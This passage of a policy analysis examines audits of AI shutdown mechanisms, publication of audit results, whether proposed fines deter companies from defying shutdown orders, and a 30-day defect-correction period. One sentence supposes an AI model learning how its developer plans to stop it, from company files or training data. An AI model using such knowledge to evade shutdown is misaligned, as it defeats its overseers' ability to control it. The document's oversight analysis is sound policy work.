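An embedded evaluator would be more likely than a yearly visitor to notice a new hall with 32 racks. Anthropic committed to such an arrangement in September, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that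 also hosts some of those employees.

A law like AB 1 could solve the problem of authority, because a company couldn't dismiss an evaluator assigned by the state. It would do less to prevent friendships between evaluators and company staff, though moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help. The state may also have few qualified people to choose from.

| | Regulator's inspectors | Hired by the operator | Assigned by the state |
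|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | Regulator | Operator | State |
| **Main strength** | Legal powers of entry | Technical skill, and no need for a new public body | Operator can't replace a strict auditor |
| **Main weakness** | Few specialists | Need for repeat business | Small pool of auditors, many with ties to the companies |
| **Status, December 2026** | Planned for UK data centres, but not for shutdowns | Legal framework passed in California; audits voluntary | Proposed in California |

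Shutdown audits would probably work best if the regulator's inspectors and specialists assigned by the state divided the work. The inspectors could check the register and witness the live test, tasks that require legal access more than specialist knowledge. The specialists could examine the script and the scheduler. The operator would pay a fixed fee to the state, so that no auditor depended on the operator for income.

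### What the public can see

An attacker could use a complete shutdown plan to shut down the service without authority or to block a real order, because the plan contains the names and phone numbers of the staff who can approve a shutdown, the format of a genuine order and the location of the breakers. An AI model might also learn how its developer intended to stop it, either by finding the plan on the company's network or by being trained on a published copy.

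Keeping audit results secret also has a drawback. If only the operator, the auditor and the regulator see them, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor was careless or the regulator ignored a serious finding. The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption from freedom-of-information laws would create this problem unless the Secretary chose to publish a conclusion.

SB 813 offers a partial compromise. Approved auditors must send the state and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and funding. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. The report covers the auditor's own standards and finances, so a reader could learn how the auditor tests shutdowns in general without finding out whether any particular company had passed.

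A regulator could publish the results of an audit but keep the shutdown instructions secret. For the invented site, it could publish the auditor's name, the date of the last full stop, how long the stop took and the number of overdue repairs. It would withhold the staff list, order channel, script and wiring diagrams. A second body, such as a legislative committee with security clearance, could read the complete file and check the regulator's work.

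Even a bare result can help an attacker if it reveals that the shutdown doesn't work. The regulator could delay publishing a serious finding until the operator has repaired the fault, but it should set a maximum delay. Otherwise, an operator could keep the failure secret by never finishing the repair.

### Whether the fines would deter a large company

The U.S. House bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day for breaking its rules on emergency orders. The table compares these maximum fines with a company's revenue from the system. The revenue figures are hypothetical except for $500 million, which is the bill's threshold for coverage.

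| Revenue per year | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share of daily revenue | $20 million fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 10% | 100% |
| $30 billion | $82 million | 2.4% | 24% |

Either fine would exceed all the revenue a company at the threshold earns from the system. A company with revenue above $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day it defied a shutdown order than it had to pay in fines. At $30 billion, a week of defiance would bring in about $575 million and cost at most $140 million in fines.

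Revenue overstates the benefit of defiance, because the company also has to pay to run the model. With revenue of $30 billion a year, defiance would be profitable only if the company kept more than 24 cents of each dollar after paying the costs that a shutdown would avoid, such as electricity. It might well keep more than that if it rents its chips on a multi-year contract, because it must then pay for them whether or not they are running.

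The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order the company to stop the model. Executives who refused to obey such an order could be in contempt of court. That would probably worry a large company more than the fine. But getting a court order takes time, and the Secretary can impose a fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

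A fine that rises with revenue would deter large companies better than a fixed one. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed ballot initiative with fines of up to 20% of a company's revenue from the state. If the developer with $30 billion in annual revenue earned a tenth of it in California, the maximum would be $600 million, equal to 30 days of the federal bill's higher fine. The initiative would also make some executives personally liable for up to $1 million per violation and set prison terms of two to six years for specified wilful and knowing conduct. Congress could more simply set the maximum daily fine at 150% of the system's daily revenue, which would be about $123 million for the same developer if the system earned all its revenue.

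The $2 million fine looks more adequate for the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism. The invented site would spend about $377,000 a year directly on its scheduled tests, so one day's fine would pay for more than five years of testing. Violations would be hard to catch, though, because the bill doesn't schedule any inspections before an order. It only lets the Secretary investigate companies and demand documents.

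### Thirty days to correct a defect

The bill gives a company 30 days to fix a technical defect after discovering it, which weakens both fines. A company that took three weeks to repair a failed shutdown command could avoid up to $420 million in fines. If the mechanism had already been broken for a year when the company noticed, a prompt repair would also cancel up to $730 million in fines for that year.

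There is a reasonable argument for some kind of correction period. If every fault led to a fine, operators that tested their equipment honestly would be fined for the faults they found, and those that never tested would avoid fines. The bill already lets the Secretary take voluntary disclosure into account when setting a fine, but a guaranteed correction period would give engineers more confidence to report faults.

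The bill doesn't specify whose discovery of the defect starts the 30-day period. CISA could settle this in its rule by treating delivery of an auditor's written finding as discovery. The period would then start on a recorded date, and the operator couldn't claim later that it had only just learned of the problem.

Congress could also limit the correction period to faults that an operator finds in its own tests or audits and reports immediately, and require temporary cover until they are fixed. A developer that found the 32 missing racks in a drill would then have a month to fix the script without a fine. If it found them only because they kept running after a real shutdown order, the fines would start on the first day.
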